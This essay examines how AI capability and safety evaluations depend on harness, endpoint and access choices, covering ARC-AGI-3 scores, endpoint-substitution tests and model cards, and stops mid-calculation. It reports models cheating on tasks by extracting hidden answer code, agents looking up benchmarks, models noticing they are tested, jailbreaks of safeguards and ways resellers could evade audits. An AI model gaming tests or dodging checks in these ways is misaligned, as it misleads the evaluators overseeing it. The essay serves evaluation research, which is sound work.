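Most evidence about what a model can do comes from tests, which require more than the model's weights. A test also needs software to load and run the weights, a prompt, and a way to control the model's memory, which tools it can use and when it stops. The exact combination of weights and these other components is called the evaluated configuration.

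In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in one configuration and 70.3% in another, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The test, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and the model must work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the model's moves with a human baseline, so 70.3% is not the share of games it solved.

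ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups that differ mainly in what the model retains from one move to the next. It calls each a "harness", the usual word for the scaffold used in a test. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and, when a conversation gets long, replaces older material with a summary, a process called "compaction".

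Harness settings can greatly change a model's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a July experiment in which keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the public puzzles from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. The official harness at the time deleted that reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

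The effect was just as large in September for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor. It scored 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning effort, for $26,098, and 99.9% in the adapter at high effort, for $18,817. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that it still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none". On this test, remembering earlier work raised the score more than additional reasoning before each move.

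The 100% result measures what GPT-6.2 Astra can do with the kind of memory OpenAI gives it in ChatGPT and the programming agent Codex, and that any API customer can switch on. The 70.3% result measures what the model can do when it relies on its own notes and works through a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models. ARC Prize reports the results separately because the harnesses "answer different evaluation questions".

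People have still compared scores from different setups. The comparison that spread in September was GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the standard setup. TNW admits that its launch coverage made this comparison without a caveat. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which is still a large improvement. In July, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Those scores came from different harnesses and different puzzles, because OpenAI used the public puzzles and ARC Prize ranks models on a mostly private set.

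### How much comes from the model and how much from the scaffold

Three leading models have scores in both setups. The adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2 is from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness, but the score is too high to have come from the standard one.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
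| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In an analysis of variance, the choice of harness accounts for about 74% of the spread in these six scores and the choice of model for about 13%. The rest comes from some models gaining more from the adapter than others. These shares depend heavily on which models are in the table. If a fourth, much weaker model scored 1% in both setups, the model would account for 86% and the harness for only 9%. The claim that "the scaffold matters more than the model" is therefore only true of a particular group of models on a particular test. It may well be true fairly often among the leading models, where most risk assessments are needed.

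The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tried to study models, scaffolds and tests together. The Princeton-led team built one system to run agents on hundreds of virtual machines at once, and used it to make 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, covering programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000. More reasoning effort lowered accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, so testers cannot find a model's best performance just by turning every setting up. In ARC Prize's tests, GPT-6 Astra also did slightly better in the adapter at high effort than at maximum.

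The leaderboard's clearest case of a scaffold effect came in December 2025. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the team's scaffold and 78% with Anthropic's Claude Code. The older Opus 4.1 had scored 51% with the team's scaffold, so results from that scaffold alone would have suggested that the newer model was worse at the task. When the team checked the grading by hand, the 78% rose to 95%, which showed that the answer key was also part of the configuration, though nobody had paid it much attention.

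A better-known scaffold does not always help. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, tried Claude Code and Codex on its own tasks in February 2026 and found no significant improvement over its simpler scaffolds. The likely explanation is that METR's scaffolds already gave the models what they needed, while the ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded something the models had been trained to use. If so, large scaffold effects mostly indicate that one of the setups is missing something important.

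Vendors also benefit from reporting large effects. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a result for a toolkit that its makers want developers to use. The toolkit was tested with Claude Opus 5, which scores 30.16% on ARC Prize's list. Outsiders can normally practise only on the public puzzles, so the gap between the two scores probably overstates what the toolkit added.

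### The choices, one by one

The right setting for each part of a configuration depends on the question the evaluation is meant to answer. Someone worried about misuse wants to know what a determined attacker could get out of the model. A customer, or a regulator looking at a product, wants to know how the product behaves as sold.

| Choice | For what an attacker could get | For how the product behaves |
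|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The most capable one an attacker could obtain | The one customers are using |
| Training to refuse | Removed | As released |
| System prompt | Written to help with the task | The product's own |
| Scaffold | The best that testers can find or build | The product's own |
| Tools | Anything an attacker could add | Those the product includes |
| Attempts | As many as an attacker could make | Usually one |
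| Tokens and time | As much as an attacker could afford | The product's normal limits |
| Safeguards outside the weights | Off, then a separate test of how to get past them | On |

The model snapshot is easy to misidentify because developers reuse names. OpenAI's o3 became famous in December 2024 for its score on the first ARC-AGI test, but OpenAI released a different model under that name the following April. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*, the preview version handled only text, had more computation available for each answer than customers would get, and had seen 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in training. OpenAI had also tuned the released version for chat. The preview's score was therefore poor evidence about the released product, although it was good evidence of what OpenAI could build.

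Testers use a "helpful-only" version of the model, if the developer has one and will share it, so that refusals don't lower the capability score. This version is trained differently, so testers can learn little from it about how often the version on sale will refuse customers. The two versions can also differ slightly in ability.

The system prompt can affect results even in a test of skill, as Anthropic found when it asked Claude Code for short replies. To estimate the best result an attacker could get, testers should write a prompt that explains the task clearly and encourages the model to check its work.

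Tools raise a different difficulty because they can help a model cheat. ARC Prize leaves code execution and web search off by default, and is especially strict about search because it could leak the private puzzles to the web. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team read its agents' logs with the help of another language model and found agents looking up the benchmark online instead of solving the task. Turning search off prevents both problems, but the test then probably underestimates what a real attacker could do, since the attacker would use a search engine.

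The number of attempts an evaluation allows should depend on how much harm a failed attempt would do. Somebody looking for a software flaw on their own computer can try a thousand times and needs to succeed only once. A company that lets an agent send payments cares whether it gets them right on the first try. ARC Prize reports a single run, not an average, so small differences near the top of its leaderboard, such as 97.7% against 97.5%, don't mean much.

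Test budgets depend on what testers can pay as well as on the question they want to answer. ARC Prize's written policy caps a run at $10,000, but its published costs for GPT-6 Astra ranged from about $17,000 to over $48,000. If ARC Prize had kept to the cap, it might have had to stop the runs early and report a lower score. A government-backed attacker could also spend more than $10,000.

Testing a model with outside safeguards switched off is right for published or stolen weights, because nothing forces anyone who has the weights to use a filter. For a hosted product, testers also need a separate test of how much work it takes to get past the filters. If a single test combines the two, a failure is hard to interpret, because the filter might have stopped a capable model or the model might have been incapable.

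### What three evaluators test

Independent evaluators choose different configurations because they are asked different questions. (What they can choose also depends on the access that a developer gives them.)

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR reports horizons under the names of models, but it tests agents, each made up of a model in one of METR's scaffolds, with tools and a large token budget. Its February 2026 comparison in effect checked whether the model's name was a fair label, and found that it roughly was for the two agents examined.

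The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview for hacking in April 2026. In the hardest exercise, the model had to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps and could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It completed the takeover in 3 of 10 attempts. If attempts were independent with a 30% chance each, five attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success. The institute instructed the model to attack and gave it access to the network, which had no active defenders. The institute therefore tested a well-funded attacker's agent against a weak target, and it was careful not to claim that the model could break into well-defended systems.

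The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, studied three DeepSeek models in September 2025 and compared them with American models. It ran the published DeepSeek weights on servers it controlled, so the model versions stayed fixed and any filters in DeepSeek's own app were excluded. The centre found that when testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This is a fair finding about the downloadable models, but it does not show how often DeepSeek's app would comply. Readers of a headline about "DeepSeek" could easily assume that it does.

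METR's result is about an agent, the British one is about an agent and a target, and the American one is about weights with their trained refusals still in place, though all three evaluators would describe their work as testing models. Their results would not be comparable even if they had all tested the same model.

### A common setup or the strongest one?

Evaluators often give every model the same scaffold, prompt and budget so that differences in scores come from the models. ARC Prize defended this approach in March 2026, arguing that the test should measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who build a system around it. There was good evidence that builders' knowledge could affect scores. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

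But the same setup does not suit every model equally well. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning from step to step, so a harness that deletes it runs them under conditions they were not trained for. The standard scores therefore partly measure how well each model performs without its earlier reasoning. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, proposed a sensible compromise in response to OpenAI's July experiment. He would still bar harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but would allow general settings available to every API customer. According to The Decoder, he conceded that this creates "a potential parity issue" between companies, but thought it acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

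Evaluators who use the strongest setup for each model give up equal treatment to find the best result anyone can get. The main weakness is that the result depends on the testers. If they spend a month improving the scaffold for one model and a day on another, the scores reflect their effort as much as the models. Scores can also get too close to the maximum to separate the models clearly. In the adapter, the three leading models score near the maximum and within three points of each other, while in the standard harness their scores span more than 30 points and Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

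The strongest setup is still the better choice for testing a claim about danger, because an attacker can use a capability whether it comes from the model or the scaffold. A test that underestimates a model can also lead a company to release something dangerous, while one that overestimates it usually leads to unnecessary safeguards. ARC-AGI-3 tests puzzle solving rather than danger, but if a company had set a capability threshold at 80% on it, GPT-6.2 Astra would have been below the threshold in the standard harness and well above it with settings that any paying customer can turn on.

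Chollet's objection to custom harnesses applies in part to risk assessment. Success with a scaffold tailored to a single known target shows that an attacker could succeed against that target after similar preparation. The 0% on the unfamiliar game is a reason not to assume the same success against other targets.

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice promise at least state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by adjusting computation, scaffolding and tools, and by fine-tuning the model. The elicitation has to match what relevant misusers could do and how the model is expected to be used, including similar scaffolding and tools. A company that sells an agent with long-term memory could therefore hardly rely on a test that deleted the model's reasoning after each step. Evaluation teams should also get the version of the model with the fewest safety measures, where one exists.

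The code also needs common setups, although it is less explicit about them. A provider that wants lighter duties for a model because it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one has to compare their benchmark scores. If the old model ran in a poor harness and the new one in a good harness, the new one will look more dangerous than it is. If the harnesses were reversed, the comparison could hide a real increase in capability. The provider should run both models in the better of the two configurations, even though this means paying to test the old model again.

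## What do outside evaluators reach through a served endpoint?

Testers control the whole configuration only when they run the weights themselves. For most leading models, they send requests to an endpoint on the company's computers and get text back. They have to trust, or check, that the model they asked for is the one that answered.

### From the tester to the weights and back

The company's software may first screen a tester's request with an input filter, which can block it or pass it to a safer model. The software may also return a stored answer to a similar earlier question without running any model. Otherwise, a router picks a machine and sometimes also chooses among several models. The software puts any hidden system prompt before the tester's text and sends the combined text to the model, whose weights the company may have compressed by quantisation. An output filter may then block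 or change the answer. The company can update each of these parts between requests.

| Part of the path | What a tester may notice | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | An error, a stock refusal or a notice that another model answered | A filter that quietly weakens or rewrites answers |
| Stored answers | Identical replies to repeated questions | Questions that the tester asks only once |
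| Routing among models | A mixture of two patterns of answers | A substitute that handles few requests, or none that look like tests |
| Hidden prompt | A shift in style or choices | Its effects can look like those of a different model |
| Compressed weights | A small statistical difference from the original weights | The lack of a trusted copy to compare with |
| Silent update | A difference from the tester's own earlier samples | The lack of earlier samples |

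Evaluators can't verify which model they have reached by asking for its name. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's model identifies itself as ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations, and that a line in the system prompt can make a substitute model identify itself as the one the customer paid for.

OpenAI's own labels are also a weak guide to which setup produced an answer. Its older interface returns a "system fingerprint" with each answer, a code meant to identify that setup. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes from six model names over two months, always with the same prompt and settings. The most stable model name, a dated snapshot of GPT-4o, returned 37 different codes, and the most common one appeared with only 18.8% of answers. GPT-4.1 returned 223. They conclude that even a dated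 name does not refer to a stable setup. But OpenAI has not documented exactly what the code covers, so many of the changes may reflect different hardware with no noticeable effect on the answers. OpenAI has also marked the code as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

The model version behind an endpoint can matter to regulators as well as researchers. After xAI's Grok generated sexualised images of minors in late 2025, authorities in Europe and the United States demanded action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it is still unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the problem.

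### Testing whether an endpoint serves the claimed weights

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the question into a statistical comparison. The tester sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the weights, then compares pairs of answers position by position. The distance between the two sources is

D = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)],

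where E means the average, p and p′ are answers from the trusted copy, q and q′ are answers from the endpoint, and k measures how many positions in two answers match. If both sources run the same model in the same way, answers match as often across the two sources as within each one, and D is about zero. To find out how large D could get by chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates it.

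With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of trials, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made.) It also detected fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were from Wikipedia.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published, while chance alone should have produced fewer than one such result. Some were as far from the published weights as an entirely different model would have been. Only two of the companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers, one of them caching and the other quantisation. Each audit cost less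 than a dollar. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and the paper discloses this.)

A dishonest company can defeat this kind of test by using a compressed model for only some answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a compressed Llama model with answers from the original. When only 20% came from the compressed version, the test flagged the endpoint about as rarely as it would flag an honest one. Text classifiers were no better than chance at telling compressed models from the originals. Benchmarks were little help either, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a standard knowledge test and its compressed version scored 77.8%. A company could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

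Comparing the probabilities a model gives to each token is a stronger check, but it requires a copy of the weights, and many companies reveal few or none of these probabilities.

Newer tests are cheaper and more sensitive. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use the fact that models asked to pick a letter, number or colour at random pick some answers more often than others. In a made-up example, the official endpoint picks the number 7 on 600 of 1,000 tries, and a reseller's endpoint picks it on 15 of 50. Combining the results gives a rate of 615 in 1,050, or 58.6%, so if both endpoints ran the same model, the reseller's should have picked 7 about 29 times. Under that assumption, the probability of a gap at least this large is less than 1 in 10,000 by the standard chi-squared test.

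Miao and colleagues ask five such questions 50 times each and combine the results. They tried all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another, and the test detected most of the swaps reliably. For the four models whose costs they analysed, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time, and an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a method that takes a few hundred requests to detect a substitute model handling only 10% of them. The method kept false alarms within a set limit on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints. Testers have to score the answers on their own hardware, so the method suits models with downloadable weights.

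None of this proves which weights produced an answer. Miao and colleagues say that they test the endpoint's behaviour, and that a hidden prompt or an added search tool can make an honest endpoint fail. A long conversation can also cause a false failure. *Contagious Fingerprints* applied a test like Gao's to honest models late in long conversations, using answers from fresh conversations as the reference, and the test wrongly rejected the models in 55–100% of repetitions. This is a serious problem for testing agents, because they produce very long transcripts. The same study built a simple classifier that recognised 98% of audit questions of several common kinds while flagging only 1% of real users' requests. A dishonest reseller could use such a classifier to send audit questions to the genuine model.

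Resellers are the most likely to cheat, and many researchers use them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 187 academic papers that had used unofficial services selling access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They tested 24 endpoints from three of these services, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's own API and about 37% through the unofficial services. Measured harmfulness was sometimes lower than at the official endpoint and sometimes nearly twice as high. A safety study that used such a service could therefore understate or overstate the named model's harmfulness.

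A company willing to cooperate could prove which model it is serving by using certain chips that run the model in a sealed area and sign each answer together with a code that identifies the weights and software. In a small trial by Cai and colleagues, this reduced tokens produced per second by less than 3% when the chip was handling many requests at once. Customers would have to trust the chip maker and whoever set up the system. Until companies agree to this, a statistical test is mostly useful for catching accidents and low-effort fraud.

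### Claude's serving faults and Meta's leaderboard entry

In August and September 2025, bugs degraded some of Claude's answers even though Anthropic was serving the right weights and not misrepresenting them. According to the company's notes, quoted in the blogger Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025), one bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, and its impact grew from August 29. Earlier bugs had affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and that Anthropic admitted it had taken too long to notice the problems. Such faults are harder to avoid because Anthropic serves Claude on three different hardware platforms.

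An evaluator working that month could have been misled without anyone intending it. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally passed 80% of a set of tasks and a misrouted request passed only 50%. In the worst hour, when the routing bug affected 16% of requests, the score would have been

0.84 × 80% + 0.16 × 50% = 75.2%.

The evaluator might have reported that the model was slightly weaker, although its weights had not changed. The score would have been accurate for the service in that hour but too low for the model itself. Repeating the test on several days is a simple precaution, though it would not have helped much with a fault that lasted a month.

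With Llama 4, the version that outside evaluators tested had different weights from the one people could download. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score belonged to a variant that Meta had optimised for conversation, which had reached second place. The launch text, reproduced in Willison (2025), did mention that this was an "experimental chat version".

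LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, which showed, according to The Decoder (2025), that the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When LMArena tested the released version, it ranked below several older models, and a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the old rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental".

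The votes may well have been a fair measure of the version people saw, but it was a mistake to treat the score as evidence about the released weights. Meta made this mistake more likely by including the score in its description of Maverick at launch. Leaderboard operators could prevent this by testing the published weights, or by comparing them with the submitted endpoint before listing a score.

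### What access evaluators had in 2026

Evaluators who work with a company can get more than its customers do. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received

- the final snapshot, through an API;
- a "railfree" version of the model, also through an API;
- the model's raw reasoning, which OpenAI does not normally show to users;
- a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex scaffold;
- written answers to questions about key safety claims.

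METR tested the final snapshot, so its results were about the version OpenAI was about to release. Access to the reasoning is also unusual. *AgentProv* (2026) cites a finding that 82.8% of commercial agent platforms show which tools an agent uses but hide its reasoning.

Even so, METR could not produce a robust measurement. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, relying partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI capabilities.

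METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. METR did not change its conclusions as a result. But it warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it free access and tokens.

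Apollo Research looks for signs that models detect when they are being tested. The news site Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. Forkast later reported a figure of 41.1% for GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. Because these figures depend on what the model writes, a lower one could mean that the model detected fewer tests or that it mentioned them less often. A checkpoint's result may also differ from the released model's if the company trained the model further before release.

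The UK's AI Security Institute tested the capabilities and safeguards of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Within six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final configuration. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* attributes this to a configuration issue. OpenAI said that other outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public had only OpenAI's word for this. The objection is fair, because the institute's finding applied to the earlier safeguards and users on launch day needed to know whether the new ones worked.

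The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models before release, but there seems to be less public information about its access.

### Is remote access enough?

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than black-box access. With black-box access, testers can only send inputs and read outputs, so they find the failures they think to look for. White-box access lets them examine the model's internal activity, calculate which small changes to an input would most affect the output, and fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. Casper and colleagues also want testers to have "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and the company's own test results, which would help them decide where to look.

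The most serious objection to giving testers the weights is that each additional person or computer with access makes theft easier, and the most dangerous models most need both testing and protection. OpenAI tightened isolation and encrypted its checkpoints for GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking, according to its *Safety overview*. But testers can use white-box tools without taking the weights away. Casper and colleagues suggest letting them run the tools through remote interfaces or work securely on the company's premises. On-site work is practicable, since a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 testing the software that monitors its agents.

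Cost is a weaker objection to deep access. Companies would have to build and staff these arrangements, and evaluators would need more computing power and different skills. Those costs are small for companies that spend billions on training, but they could mean that only a few evaluators get deep access.

Remote access is also the right kind for testing filters, account checks and hidden prompts, which the weights do not contain. The UK AI Security Institute reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested. It also found that, of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain malicious requests as the other. Both findings are about deployed systems, and neither required access to the weights.

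Casper and colleagues are therefore right about claims that a model *cannot* do something dangerous, and about tendencies that a model might conceal in its answers. But one successful attack through the public endpoint is enough to show that a product's safeguards can fail.

| What the evaluator gets | What it can support | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The public endpoint | The product behaved this way on these dates | What the weights could do without the safeguards |
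| An endpoint for an early snapshot | That snapshot can do at least this much | Whether the released version is the same |
| The final snapshot without safeguards, with its reasoning | A good estimate of what the model can do with the testers' tools | What fine-tuning would add, and how well the product's safeguards work |
| The weights, or white-box tools for them | What fine-tuning brings out, and some evidence about hidden tendencies | How the filters and account checks perform |
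| The company's internal systems and logs | How staff use the model, and whether monitoring catches misbehaviour | Changes after the evaluators leave |
| Written assurances | The company has committed itself to a statement | Whether the statement is true |

Evaluators could at least make it easier to check whether a company released what they tested. An evaluator with early access could record a model's answers to a few thousand short questions, then repeat some of the questions at the public endpoint after launch. At the prices Miao and colleagues give, recording the answers would cost up to about a dollar, and each later check would cost less than five cents. A mismatch would not reveal the cause, since a new system prompt could also produce one, but the evaluator would have a specific question to ask the company.

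## Do model cards and system cards describe different things?

When developers release a new model, they report most of their own tests in a document called a "model card" or a "system card". Both kinds of card mix tests of different units, although the names suggest that a model card covers the weights and a system card covers everything built around them. The companies that adopted "system card" also did not all mean the same thing by "system".

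### Where the names came from

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) so that people choosing between models could compare them on fairness and ethics as well as accuracy. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists the template's nine sections: basic details of the model, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, numerical results, ethical questions, and caveats and advice. Factors are the groups of people and the conditions for which a model might perform differently, such as age or lighting.

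*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) notes that the model card proposal included two sample cards, one for a smile detector and one for a detector of toxic comments. Each model did one job, so its developers could state the intended use and test the model on the people it would affect. This is much harder with a general-purpose language model, because nobody can list all its uses. Even the original model card covered more than the weights, since the same weights may suit one intended use and not another.

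Meta introduced system cards in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (February 23, 2022). Its Instagram team had already written model cards, but Meta wanted to examine a whole AI system instead of "one-off models", including how one model's output feeds into others and how the results affect groups of users. The pilot card explained how Instagram ranks posts. The current version, *Instagram Feed AI system*, describes several models that work together and change often. It leaves out suggested posts and advertisements, which other systems select. Meta later published 22 such cards, 14 of them for Facebook. They explain a product to its users rather than report on its dangers.

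OpenAI drew on both ideas for its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022. It explained that its document often analysed the system, including measures outside the model such as access controls, filters on prompts and images, and monitoring for abuse. It gave nearly the same explanation in the GPT-4 system card of March 2023. So for OpenAI a system was one model plus its safeguards, while for Meta it was a group of models running part of a product. But much of the GPT-4 card compared an early version of the model with the launch version, and the differences mostly reflected further training of the model's weights.

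Anthropic published "model cards" for Claude 2 in 2023 and Claude 3 in 2024, then switched to "system card" with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It does not seem to have given a reason. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 still describes the subject as a "large language model".

Google has kept the older name, "model card". Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) states that Google's model cards give essential information about a model, including its limitations, safety performance and "mitigation approaches". OpenAI chose the word "system" because of mitigations outside the model, so the two companies use different names for much the same contents. OpenAI also uses both names. Its *Deployment safety* lists system cards for the GPT-6 models and a "model card" for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. That classifier does one narrow job, like Mitchell's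 examples, and this may be the only case where the choice of name is informative.

### What the latest cards test

The latest main cards from OpenAI and Anthropic are both from November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the models Astra and Sol, and Anthropic's card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. In late November, the index in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* included Gemini 4 Argon but not Gemini 4 Neon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) had announced on November 18 in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. Neon may have a card that the index did not yet include. The table uses Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) because it covers Argon's dangers at more length than the model card does.

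| Unit | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 | Anthropic, Fable and Mythos 5.2 | Google, Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Difficult prompts and jailbreaks, without outside safeguards | Studies of the model's internal activity | Fixed question sets on weapons |
| Weights with scaffold | Hacking, AI research tasks, behaviour as an agent | Hacking, automated behavioural audit, escapes from sandboxes | Hacking, loss of control |
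| Release version with safeguards | Production safeguards | Some tests of harmful requests | Coverage of misuse safeguards, resistance to jailbreaks |
| Product | Little | Pilot use, part of a biology exercise | Little |

The sorting takes some judgement. OpenAI's column is based on the assumption that OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 under the same conditions as GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The other columns are sorted by what each test requires. Hacking, for example, counts as a test of the weights with a scaffold because the model has to use tools. The section list and quotations behind Anthropic's column come from *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

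In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), safety scores in similar-looking tables apply to different units. OpenAI ran the difficult prompts without the safeguards outside the model, to check the model's underlying behaviour. It also ran its jailbreak tests on the model alone, and notes that these measure only one layer of protection. But it tested answers to users under 18 with the protections for teenagers switched on. A reader who compared the tables could easily attribute to training a result that came partly from the added protections.

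The amount of reasoning can also differ between tests in one card. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explained that it ran safety tests at its lowest reasoning settings, because most use is at those settings, and capability tests at its highest. Each choice suits its purpose, but the two sets of scores describe different configurations of the same weights. The safety scores therefore don't cover use at the highest setting, where capability was measured.

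The main omission from the cards is the product. None of the three companies seems to report how often its finished product causes harm in normal use, or to test the agents that customers build through the API. OpenAI reports error rates on difficult prompts, but warns that they don't represent ordinary traffic because the prompts come from cases its earlier models handled badly. Rates of harm in normal use would be hard to produce before launch, but a company could add them a few months later from its own logs.

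Anthropic's biology exercise shows how a product can affect a result that appears to measure a model. Teams of people used Mythos 5.2 on two research scenarios. In the one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But the teams had significant practical problems, which Anthropic attributed to particular product interfaces and tools and not necessarily to the model's abilities. A better interface might therefore improve the teams' results without any change to the model's weights.

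Google concludes in its report that AI is not significantly speeding up its AI research from end to end. This finding does not belong in any row of the table because it is about the company, and it could change if staff reorganised their work around the same model.

### Four refusal rates under one name

The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, shows how much a result can depend on the configuration. In one test, SecureBio asked the model to help get dangerous genetic sequences past DNA suppliers' screening.

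| Configuration of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| "Railfree", with no biological safeguards | 0% |
| First version with the biology classifiers off | 2.1% |
| Updated version with the biology classifiers off | 100% |
| All versions with production safeguards | 100% |

SecureBio received access on October 26 and reported the 2.1% in its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied the updated version. If SecureBio had tested only the production version, it would have found 100% throughout and missed the weakness in the underlying model. That weakness mattered because an attacker might get past the classifiers and because OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers.

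The case also makes it harder to separate weights from safeguards. SecureBio describes the variants as having the same underlying checkpoint, yet with the same classifiers off, one refused almost nothing and another refused everything. OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company could make the model refuse more for users it considered risky. If OpenAI did something similar here, part of the model's refusal behaviour depends on a setting that the company can change without further training. A card would then need to give the setting as well as the model's name.

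### One card for several models or a product

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, describes something closer to a product than a model. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT agent as "a new agentic model", but its description includes a remote browser, a terminal with limited network access and connections to services such as Google Drive. The card also has a section on risks specific to the product. The broader scope made sense, since an agent can read hostile instructions on a web page only if it can open the page.

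The GPT-5 card of August 2025 covered several models. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them, with smaller models for users who had reached their limits. OpenAI reported separate results for the main models, but users met the combination. Suppose the fast model answers 2% of difficult prompts unsafely and the reasoning model 0.5%. If the router sends 90% of those prompts to the fast model, the product's rate is

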